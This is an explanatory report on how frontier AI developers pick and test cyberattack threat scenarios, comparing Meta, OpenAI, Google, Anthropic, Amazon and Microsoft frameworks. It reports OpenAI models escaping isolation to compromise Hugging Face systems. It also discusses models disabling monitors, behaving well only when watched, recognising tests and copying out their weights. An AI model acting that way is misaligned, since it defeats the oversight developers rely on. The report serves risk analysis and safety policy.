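# Cybersecurity threat scenarios in frontier AI risk frameworks: how they are chosen and how complete they can be

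## What a cyber threat scenario is and what it decides

In a frontier AI framework, the developer of a highly capable AI model sets out which severe harms its models must not make possible, how it will test for them, and what it will do if the results are concerning. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all name advanced cyberattacks as a key risk in their frameworks, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which all six belong.

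Cyberattacks range from a teenager guessing passwords to a state cutting the power to a city, so no developer can test a model for them in general. Developers therefore break the danger down into threat scenarios. A threat scenario describes a path from an actor with access to a model, or from the model itself, to a specific harm. The scenarios that a developer uses to judge its models make up the framework's threat catalogue. Developers produce the catalogue through threat modelling, which means asking who could cause harm, by which steps, and what would stop them. They adopted this practice from cybersecurity and national security.

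Such frameworks are only a few years old. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in late 2023, and the research organisation METR published a primer on policies of this kind, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more than a dozen later published frameworks. California has since made such documents compulsory for some developers through Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can meet them by following a code of practice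 that calls for a written framework. Companies revise their frameworks often. Meta announced the second version of its framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and Google issued version 3.1 of its own on 17 April. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

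### The parts of a scenario

In an invented example, five people with little technical training use an AI model to help them extort money from a company that runs hospitals. They break into its network, copy patient records, encrypt the systems the wards depend on, and demand a ransom. Ambulances have to drive further, surgeons postpone operations, and some patients die.

The actor here is a small group with low skill and a criminal motive. The group's skill determines what it could have done without the model's help. The most skilled actors, which security specialists call advanced persistent threats, are well-funded groups that can stay inside a network for months, and many of them work for states. The actor can also be the model itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's own models, during internal cybersecurity tests, got past the controls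 meant to isolate them and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

The next part of the scenario is how the five get access to the model. If they use a commercial service, the developer can train the model to refuse them, watch for suspicious requests and close their account. If they can download the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), they can retrain it until it no longer refuses, and the developer can't see what they ask it to do. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta assumes that an attacker using a closed service will try to trick the model with clever prompts. For a model with open weights, it adds an attacker who trains the model further.

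The target here is a hospital company with ordinary security. A scenario has to specify how well defended the target is, since the same attack may work against a clinic and fail against a bank. Several developers refer to "hardened" targets or security best practice, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes there is little agreement on what best practice means.

Specialists call the sequence of stages in an attack, from reconnaissance to final effect, a kill chain. For the hospital it might run like this:

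1. The group collects the names and addresses of staff.
2. It sends an email that persuades one of them to give up a password.
3. From that employee's account it gains the rights of an administrator.
4. It moves from machine to machine until it reaches the patient records and the backups.
5. It copies the records, encrypts the systems and sends its demand.

Analysts use MITRE ATT&CK as a common vocabulary for such stages. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes it as a database of the tactics and techniques that cyberattackers use. A tactic is the aim of a step, such as getting in, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as the deceptive email.

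The bottleneck is the stage that requires the most skill, time or money from attackers. Suppose our five attackers can write a passable email but don't know how to become administrators or cross the network unnoticed. A model that improves their emails would get them into the network sooner, but they still couldn't get any further. To change the result, they would need a model that could guide them through the third and fourth stages. That ability is this scenario's enabling capability, meaning what a model must be able to do for the scenario to work.

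Uplift is how much a model improves an attacker's success, speed or cost compared with the tools available without it. Developers measure it against different baselines. In a June 2025 Frontier Model Forum survey, Anthropic's initial assessment of a model used a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared a model with the tools then available, including models that anyone could download. The same model may give our group a great deal of uplift by the 2023 baseline and almost none by the moving one. The moving baseline has a weakness the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little uplift to cross a threshold, but the total keeps growing.

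A small change to the story can produce a different scenario. In the version above, the group relies on a stolen password. If the model instead finds a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, in the program doctors use to log in from home, the harm is the same. But the bottleneck is now finding the flaw, the enabling capability is vulnerability research, and the hospital cannot protect itself by installing the latest updates. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every company treats finding zero-days as a major marker of danger.

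The remaining element is the harm, which might rule out the hospital case altogether because frameworks deal with catastrophic outcomes. No standard figure exists, but the Forum's 2025 report describes them as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It cites the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which reserves "catastrophic" for events with more than 1,000 deaths or damage of tens of billions of pounds. An attack on one hospital company would be a grave crime but would probably fall well short of that. To bring it within a framework, the threat modeller would have to explain how the harm grows, for example because the same five people can now attack two hundred hospitals at once, or because all the hospitals depend on one supplier.

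### From scenario to release decision

A scenario matters in practice only because the developer uses it to set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the framework requires more testing or safeguards. The developer then tests the model against that threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards, and someone then decides whether to release the model.

One scenario in Meta's framework closely resembles the hospital case. In it, an AI system contributes substantially to breaking into an environment with security typical of its kind, for a purpose such as ransom, at much lower cost or in much less time than attackers would otherwise need. Meta's examples of enabling capabilities include running a whole intrusion without being detected and producing personalised deceptive emails on a massive scale.

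Testing starts with simple exercises, many of them capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. Meta scores them by the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If the model scores below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta concludes that the risk is "moderate or lower" and does not require the realistic tests. If it scores higher in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high", holds back the planned deployment, and moves on to harder tasks, such as breaking into a network of several machines with standard defences. Compromising one such network from end to end without triggering an alert is one of Meta's examples of a result that would confirm the rating. Meta may then deploy the model only with safeguards that it has validated and that reduce the risk to moderate.

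*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels that OpenAI uses. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

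These levels have begun to affect who gets which model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed one of the company's models at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that OpenAI has released another model with that rating, GPT-6 Cyber, only to a small group of vetted customers.

### Capability thresholds and outcome thresholds

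OpenAI and Meta define their thresholds differently. OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do. Its Critical level, for example, applies to a model that can find zero-days and build working attacks on them in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The definition doesn't specify a victim, an attacker or a motive. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how the company sets this kind of threshold. Google analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then defines the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it, so the scenarios shape the threshold but are mostly absent from its wording.

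An outcome threshold keeps the focus on the harms to be prevented. Meta starts with those harms, works back to scenarios that could produce them, and rates a model by whether it could substantially contribute to any of those scenarios. Meta's reason for this order is that the catastrophes we want to avoid stay much the same from year to year, while models' abilities change.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind, largely because capabilities are easier to measure than risk itself. Outcome thresholds tie the model directly to harm in the world, but they require realistic and comprehensive scenarios, which are difficult to write and test. The two kinds also overlap. The Forum classes Google's cyber threshold as a capability threshold, but under the wording it recorded in January 2026, a model meets the threshold if it gives enough uplift to add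 expected harm "at severe scale". Testing the model cannot establish that on its own. Meta, the only firm in the Forum's table with an outcome threshold, still has to test for capabilities.

The choice between capability and outcome thresholds also affects what happens when a scenario is missing. A capability threshold can catch a danger that nobody thought of if it depends on an ability already on the list. For example, a developer that tests for zero-day discovery because it worries about attacks on hospitals will also learn something about the risk to water plants. The threshold will miss a danger that depends on an unlisted ability, such as deceiving thousands of people at once over months. An outcome threshold such as "large-scale casualties" in principle covers every way of causing that outcome, but developers still base their tests on the scenarios that somebody wrote down.

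### Two kinds of gap

A catalogue may therefore omit a serious attack path, or it may include one that the developer's tests fail to measure. Scenario coverage is the share of all serious attack paths that the catalogue contains. Test coverage is the share of the catalogue's scenarios that the tests measure.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 report contains an example of poor scenario coverage. Frameworks concentrate on amateurs who gain new abilities, and they generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, even though such groups may be capable of the greatest harm. Microsoft's highest level does include expert actors, however, and Meta writes that its scenarios take states into account. If the five amateurs in our example were instead a state's own hackers, they could already break into one hospital, and a model might let them break into two hundred. If the catalogue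 contains only the amateurs, no test measures how much the model helps the state's hackers. The Forum suggests that experts may gain little in the near term, but testing only novices can't show whether that is true.

Test coverage can fall short even when the catalogue includes the right scenario. Many developers test models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can safely attempt a multi-stage attack. The same report warns that these ranges may miss real conditions because they contain no defenders. A model may complete the hospital scenario on a range, but nobody has measured whether it would succeed against a security team that notices the intruder and shuts the accounts down. Unlike a missing scenario, which gives the developer no result, such a test gives a result that is likely to mislead the developer into overrating the model.

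Suppose that twenty serious attack paths exist, the catalogue contains ten of them, and the tests measure eight of those ten. Test coverage is then 8/10, or 80%, and scenario coverage is 10/20, or 50%. The tests reach 8 of the 20 paths, or 40%, which is the product of the two figures. This calculation treats all paths as equally dangerous, which they are not. A developer can count the paths in its catalogue and the paths it tests, and an outsider with enough access could check those counts, but nobody can count all the serious paths that exist. A developer could therefore raise its test coverage to 100% and still not know what share of the real danger it had examined.

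Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. That follows only if every path to severe harm requires at least one listed capability. Google claims less than that, referring to the "main foreseeable paths", and Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

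Both companies keep looking for new risks, and Meta's critical rating can cover novel dangers that Meta cannot yet measure. But these provisions apply to a danger only after somebody notices it. Until then, the developer does not test for it. Unless a test for something else reveals it, the developer adds no safeguard against it and releases the model with an acceptable rating.

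## How developers choose their scenarios, from their own documents

Of the six developers in the Frontier Model Forum, Meta gives the most explicit account of how it decides which cyberattacks to test for. The second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026, lists the steps Meta follows, the criteria a danger has to meet, and the resulting scenarios. OpenAI borrowed most of those criteria.

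### How Meta gets from outcomes to tests

Meta works backwards from the outcomes it wants to prevent. It holds workshops with experts from inside and outside the company to look for outcomes or scenarios missing from its list. For certain kinds of catastrophe, it also has to work with government officials, who have knowledge needed for a proper assessment. It then traces the causal pathways that might be enough to produce an outcome, and these become the threat scenarios. Finally, it identifies the enabling capabilities a model would need for each scenario and designs tests for them.

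Meta runs these exercises periodically, and also when a new model has unfamiliar capabilities or when a model looks likely to contribute substantially to a scenario already on the list. New candidates can also come from literature reviews, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. Meta acknowledges that experts disagree considerably about how AI capabilities will develop and when, but does not explain in its framework how it settles such disagreements. Nor does it name the people it consults, and different participants might well produce a different list.

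To enter the framework, a danger has to meet four criteria:

- Plausible: it must be possible to identify a causal pathway to the outcome and to define at least one scenario along it that Meta can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the outcome would have large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools and resources but without general-purpose AI. The description can include the scale of the harm, the kind of actor and the cost.
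- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the effects immediately, or the effects would be inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them.

Meta's definition of plausibility requires both a causal pathway that can be traced and a scenario that can be rehearsed, and a threat may meet only one of these requirements. Suppose that attackers disrupt a country's banks for a year, until customers no longer trust the banks with their savings. The causal pathway is easy to follow, but the reaction of millions of depositors can't be rehearsed in a laboratory. This danger is plausible in the ordinary sense of the word but may not meet Meta's definition.

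Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms will not meet its criteria, for instance because they unfold gradually or because people can partly repair them. It leaves those to safety processes outside the framework. In the footnote where it declines to claim that its list is complete, Meta also mentions possible "unknown unknowns". It therefore acknowledges that the framework leaves out some dangers it has considered and may also omit others it has never thought of.

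Meta does not publish the detailed steps within each scenario, or the full set of enabling capabilities, because it is still working out how to balance transparency against security. The caution is reasonable, since a complete attack plan with its hardest stages marked would help attackers. But without these details, an outside specialist who can see that Meta is worried about ransom attacks on companies cannot check whether Meta has left out a stage or picked the right bottleneck.

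### Meta's three cyber outcomes

The cyber part of the framework has three outcomes, with one scenario for each.

Cyber 1 is a substantial reduction in the difficulty or cost of a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Its scenario, TS.1.1, resembles the attack on the hospital company, although the attackers might steal a company's most valuable intellectual property instead of demanding a ransom. Meta's list of enabling capabilities includes developing malware that reliably evades common detection products and mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could.

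Cyber 2 concerns zero-days. In TS.2.1, a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. It does so for much less money or time than would be feasible without frontier AI, and the result is again large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

Cyber 3 is large-scale fraud, extortion and scams. TS.3.1 includes "pig butchering", in which a swindler befriends a victim over weeks or months before persuading them to hand over their savings. At present, people have to write to each victim, maintain the false identities and move the money. In Meta's scenario, an AI system does much of this work. It might run tens of thousands of realistic accounts across several platforms, or move money through chains of bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets while adapting to anti-money-laundering controls.

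Meta assesses Cyber 3, the fraud scenario, differently from the other two. For break-ins and zero-days, it uses hacking tests of increasing difficulty, with numerical thresholds. For fraud, it first studies how current scams work, looks for the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove, and writes a test for each.

Meta puts no figure on "large-scale casualties" or "significant financial loss", so two analysts could disagree about whether a $500 million theft qualifies. The Cyber 1 scenario also involves a target with typical security, but one of its example capabilities is intruding into "hardened" corporate networks. A model that could break into an ordinary hospital but not a well-defended bank would fit the scenario without having that capability. The mismatch may just be loose wording, since Meta's realistic tests use standard defences.

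### What Meta changed between 2025 and 2026

The earlier list was narrower, partly because in version 1.1 of its framework Meta (2025) asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies sell models that would serve a ransomware gang equally well, neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the gang could use the other. The main standard in version 2 is whether a model could "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Both models in the example could meet it. Version 2 keeps the old phrase in one of its two routes to a critical rating, which applies when a model could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

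The targets have changed too. Meta's 2025 scenario for a corporate break-in required a fully updated environment with state-of-the-art security practices, and an attack automated from beginning to end. Our hospital company example would have met neither requirement, because it involved ordinary security and five human attackers. Version 2 includes ordinary targets and allows for people doing part of the work. But the new outcome requires casualties or financial loss, while the old Cyber 1, as worded, required only the compromise itself.

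Meta also made a smaller change to its baseline in 2026. In 2025 it called an outcome net new if nobody could achieve it with "existing tools and resources", which might include AI models already on the market. Once one developer had released a model that made an outcome possible, that outcome could stop counting as new for every other developer. The 2026 criterion avoids this by excluding general-purpose AI from the comparison, so it should be less prone to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. However, Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the control group access to existing AI models, so its experiments may measure a smaller difference than a comparison without general-purpose AI would.

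In 2025, Meta also used scenarios differently. Each described one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so if a model failed at that part, Meta could conclude that nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe. This holds only if the part is essential, because an attacker who finds a way around it can still cause the catastrophe with a model that failed the test. If the model succeeded, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers further along the path. Any it found would become new scenarios, and the model could then move down from the critical rating to the high one. In version 2, Meta tries to simulate whole pathways and no longer describes this route to a lower rating.

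The new framework may not be stricter overall. More models should qualify for the high rating, but the rating now has milder consequences. Version 1.1 attached the instruction "stop development" to the critical level and "do not release" to the high level. In version 2, Meta may proceed in both cases if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate.

### Listing failed controls instead of harms

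Version 2 adds a risk domain called loss of control, in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain it. For this domain, Meta stops working backwards from particular catastrophes because it thinks many of them are not reasonably foreseeable. It instead defines the outcomes as failures of a few controls, having observed that many different paths to disaster involve those same failures.

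Meta currently has two scenarios. In the first, it could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, either because new capabilities appear faster than Meta can test them or because the model behaves differently in tests. In the second, it could lose the ability to monitor a model in operation, if the model disables its monitors or learns to behave acceptably only where it is monitored. Meta assumes that a system that has stopped performing as intended would eventually cause catastrophic harm, so an evaluator who catches a model corrupting its monitor doesn't have to know what the model would have done next.

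This method still depends on a complete list, though the list of controls is shorter. That list does not yet include containment. Meta describes a model that exploits security flaws to copy its own weights out of the company, but classes this as an "emerging" threat that needs new kinds of tests. This is a notable gap for cybersecurity, because a model that breaks out of the system meant to hold it is carrying out a cyberattack.

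A threat modeller could apply the same idea to attacks on other organisations by listing ways their defences could fail, such as updates that arrive too late or intrusions that nobody notices. This would be harder because Meta can inspect its own monitors but not the defences of every hospital.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, so some of what follows may change, although the company was still applying the framework's Critical level that September.

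OpenAI applies its criteria to broad areas of capability rather than to individual scenarios. It tracks an area most closely if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria. Four of them closely follow Meta's, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. The fifth is that the risk must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Meta's rule about simulation has a similar effect, but Meta includes it in the definition of "plausible".

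OpenAI defines the size of the harm more precisely than Meta does. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI also suggests using the tools available in 2021 as a baseline for deciding what is net new.

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI worries that, at this level, an increase in the kinds of attacks that already occur could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

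At the Critical level, OpenAI is concerned with novel operations, which it considers the most serious threat in general because they are unpredictable and scarce. A model can qualify through the zero-day route described in section 1, or by devising and carrying out a new strategy against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI imagines a single actor using such a model against military or industrial systems, or against OpenAI itself.

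OpenAI also has an undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework that the European code of practice requires. The harms it covers include a model's material contribution, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. The financial figure in the Preparedness Framework is at least a hundred times higher.

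OpenAI's three cyber tiers hardly differ from the levels it already had, despite the much lower figure. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical. Tier 2 repeats most of the definition of High and adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations. Tier 1 covers help that is no better than public resources provide, but also material technical help with attacks that use known methods. Such attacks could cost more than $1 billion, so a model in the lowest tier could still contribute to a harm that the document covers. OpenAI does, however, consider other evidence before it accepts a risk.

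### Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft

Google describes its method more briefly. It looks for candidate risks in its internal risk taxonomies, the expertise of its staff and outside research. It has developed specific scenarios for each risk domain and targets its tests at them, but the framework contains only the resulting thresholds. The only threshold for cyberattacks is added harm "at severe scale", measured against a world without generative AI. Google explains little in this document about what it means by the "main foreseeable paths" to that harm, although researchers at Google DeepMind have separately published a study of attack chains.

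On 17 April 2026, version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced "tracked capability levels" for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. It set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for a model's ability to evade oversight. It set none for cyberattacks, though Google may add more levels later. If a model made it easier to extort money from small hospitals, and the expected harm was significant but not severe, it would reach no cyber level, and any response would have to come from Google's other safety policies.

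Anthropic has moved away from a fixed list. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 14 May 2025, the cyber capability of concern was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the examples included new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware, and extensive intrusions that are hard to detect.

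Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, explaining that capability levels set in advance had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high.

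Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now puts much of its threat modelling in separate Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. These cover how models might pose threats, what the models can do and what safeguards are in place. Anthropic can therefore revise a scenario without rewriting its policy, which is useful because attackers change their methods often, but outsiders will find it harder to hold the company to a stable list. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public log of policy changes. The main revisions listed for versions 3.1 to 3.3 concern AI research, outside review and chemical and biological weapons, and none is specific to cyberattacks.

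According to the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 record, a model reaches Amazon's threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon compares the model with other publicly available research and tools, so the baseline changes as they do.

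Microsoft defines four levels of cybersecurity risk. At the lowest level, a model can gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan an attack. At the medium level, it helps an unskilled person with simple deception, such as phishing. At the high level, it gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. At the critical level, it helps an unskilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to use new strategies against hardened targets.

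### A common recipe and different lists

The Frontier Model Forum has drawn up a general method for threat modelling from discussions among these companies. It advises developers to set out kill chains using established frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK and STRIDE, which sorts threats into types. Developers should state their assumptions about attackers' skills, tools and resources, and about which vulnerabilities and intentions are in scope. They should then identify the worst outcomes by studying past disasters, surveying experts and holding workshops. The Forum's historical examples are the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017.

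The next step is to find the bottlenecks where AI would help an attacker most. Teams can do this through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an attack stage by stage. The Forum also recommends industry data, such as the security firm Mandiant's annual report on the attacks its staff have investigated. Developers should consider linking each threat model to particular tests, and they should revise the models as attackers change their methods.

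Although the companies share this method, their lists differ considerably. The table below uses the Forum's January 2026 wording for Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic's entry predates the rewrite of its policy.

| Framework | Actor | Target | Degree of automation | Harm | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled person | Any with new, high-value vulnerabilities | Model helps find flaws and automates their exploitation | None stated in the threshold | No |
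| Anthropic, version 2.2 | None named | None named | Enhancement or automation | "Destructive" attacks, no figure | No |
| Google, version 3.1 | None named | None named | Any help that gives enough uplift | Added expected harm "at severe scale" | No |
| Meta, version 2 | State and non-state, high and low skill | Organisations with typical security; popular software; individuals | From substantial help to automated discovery of flaws | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Yes |
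| Microsoft | Low to medium skill; experts at the critical level | Critical infrastructure; hardened targets | Help to human attackers | "Highly disruptive or destructive" attacks | Phishing, at the medium level |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None named | Reasonably hardened targets; hardened critical systems | Whole operations or discovery of flaws | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
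| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Small organisations at tier 2 | As above | From help with known methods to whole operations | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | No |

These differences could affect how developers treat the same model. For example, a model that can maintain thousands of fake friendships for scammers but cannot find software vulnerabilities would fall under one of Meta's scenarios. The cyber thresholds at Amazon and OpenAI do not cover it, and Microsoft's framework would probably place it at the medium level. Google might cover it under a separate, exploratory threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. Meta's interest in fraud may be partly because it owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where scammers can look for victims.

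The lists agree more closely about who benefits from AI and how. The Forum finds that nearly all the thresholds centre on two scenarios: a model enables a person with little expertise to carry out a sophisticated attack, or it carries out the whole attack itself.

Highly skilled attackers, for whom most frameworks set no threshold, fit neither scenario well. Meta takes them into account, but none of its three published cyber scenarios specifies how a model would help them. Thresholds that name no actor, such as Google's, could in principle cover help to a state, but they include no instruction to test for it. The Forum suggests that skilled groups may pay more attention to international norms and may gain little at first, but it offers no measurements for either view. It also leaves open how to compare a small benefit to many novices with a large benefit to one group.

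### Four candidates and Meta's criteria

Meta does not publish the candidate scenarios it rejected, but its criteria are clear enough that we can apply them to four dangers and see which criteria each might fail. The verdicts below are our interpretation, and Meta's experts might decide some of them differently.

A model that finds zero-days in popular software and exploits them automatically clearly meets all four criteria, and it appears on Meta's list as Cyber 2. The pathway is well understood, and a tester can simulate it by giving the model a large body of real code. If the software runs in enough hospitals or banks, the harm could be catastrophic. Finding vulnerabilities in hours that would take a team of experts a month would be new in both cost and scale, and victims would be harmed before anyone had written a fix.

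Many small ransomware attacks are harder to judge against the criteria. If a model let criminals carry out 5,000 extra attacks in a year, each costing the victim $2 million, the losses would total $10 billion, although no single attack would be close to catastrophic. A tester can simulate one attack and estimate the rest, and the scale may well be new. But the losses build up over the year, during which companies can improve their defences and the police can make arrests. On a strict reading, the criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" therefore excludes this scenario, and Meta's own example of a harm that may fail the criteria is one that unfolds gradually.

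Cyber 3 is also a harm of this kind. Each scam victim loses an amount that matters mainly to that victim, and the losses are catastrophic only when added together. The wording of Cyber 3 also includes extortion, which is what ransomware gangs do. Meta would have had trouble keeping this outcome if it read its fourth criterion strictly. The other frameworks don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's High level is partly about the volume of existing attacks, which suggests that small attacks count when there are enough of them, but the figures in OpenAI's other framework apply to a single incident, and none of the 5,000 would reach them.

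A model might let a state's hackers sabotage a foreign power grid with a tenth of the staff they need today. The danger is plausible, and a long blackout could be catastrophic and immediate, but whether the scenario counts as "net new" depends on how somebody at the workshop phrases it. "A state sabotages one grid" fails the criterion, because this actor can already do that. "A state sabotages ten grids at once with the staff it used to need for one" meets it, because Meta allows the description to include scale and cost.

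The last candidate is a model that attacks on its own initiative. This is no longer speculative, because OpenAI's models did something similar when they compromised systems at Hugging Face. Such an attack could meet the criteria for catastrophic, new and immediate harm if the target were important enough. However, the candidate is hard to keep under the plausibility criterion, which requires a scenario that Meta can simulate. Ordering a model to attack a network tests its ability, but gives little evidence of whether it would attack without orders. A tester who gives no orders may have to wait a long time, and the model may recognise the test.

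In practice Meta keeps part of it. It lists evading or disabling monitors as a failure in control, but still lists breaking out of containment as an emerging threat. OpenAI made a similar division in 2025. It classed the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction as a subject for further research, because the threat model was not ready for full tracking. But in explaining the High cyber level, it noted that a model with this ability could get past the safeguards that confine it and compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

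### Why the filters exist and what they remove

The developers have good reasons for filtering. Meta wants its framework to be practical and its decisions to be based on evidence. If nobody can test for a danger, the developer has no test result to justify holding back a model. Meta also argued in the first version of its framework that concentrating on the most urgent outcomes was better than spreading its efforts across many theoretical risks. OpenAI similarly defends its high bar for severe harm as a way to give the gravest risks the attention they deserve. Every realistic test takes skilled people away from other work, so a developer that tried to cover several hundred scenarios could end up testing all of them badly.

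How easily a developer can simulate an attack has little to do with how dangerous it is. A computer can reproduce a software flaw almost perfectly, but it is much worse at reproducing a frightened population, a failing water system or a year of slowly worsening crime. Between two equally serious dangers, these criteria therefore favour the one that takes place inside a computer and ends quickly.

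The effect shows in the dangers the companies have set aside. Meta is concerned that attackers could exploit AI systems that operate power grids or water treatment plants, but it lists this danger under "physical autonomy" rather than cyber, among outcomes for which it considers current tests too immature. OpenAI regards its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. If so, the first good evidence of the danger may come from people already using the model.

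Dangers in these provisional categories still receive some attention. OpenAI requires an extra report on safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, whenever a model reaches a High or Critical level in any area OpenAI tracks. Its research on autonomous attacks therefore has some influence over release decisions. Meta promises further research on its emerging outcomes. For now, a model's skill at operating a power grid would not by itself give it a high rating, unless Meta invoked its provision for novel risks.

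Meta's decision to keep Cyber 3 suggests that the filters need not be so restrictive. In this scenario, a swindler befriends thousands of victims over months and gradually takes their savings, which no cyber range can reproduce. Meta plans instead to test the bottlenecks separately, such as managing false accounts and moving money past banks' controls.

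## Scenarios built from attack records and expert estimates

Because a workshop's list depends on who attends, researchers have tried two ways to find a more reliable basis for scenarios. A team at Google DeepMind started from records of real attacks and identified which stages require the most resources from attackers. The research organisation SaferAI asked security experts for the probability that an attacker completes each stage, then used the answers to calculate how much harm a model might add. Both groups published far more of their reasoning than Meta and OpenAI do in their frameworks.

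### Google DeepMind's seven attack chains

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group catalogued them, partly by watching how known state-linked hackers from over 20 countries used Google's Gemini model. Many of the attempts were modest, such as looking up published vulnerabilities, getting help with malicious scripts, inventing company profiles, or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive. The researchers also used Mandiant's investigations and a public database of major cyber incidents.

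They then selected types of attack by how often they occur, how much harm they can do and how much AI might help. Seven remained:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly intercepts messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a web form
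- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

Rodriguez and colleagues compare this set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. They would revise the set as attackers change their habits, and track how much AI lowers the cost of the attacks in it.

To find out which stages of an attack cost the most, the team recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts and chose thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. These included Stuxnet, NotPetya, and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, which resembles the hospital scenario. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many working days and how much money a security specialist of median skill at Google would need to repeat each stage without AI. Two experts estimated each of seven attacks. One expert estimated each of the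 other six, and a colleague then commented on the estimates. The researchers converted the working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing malware and other tools) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
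| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (stealing, spying or destroying) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
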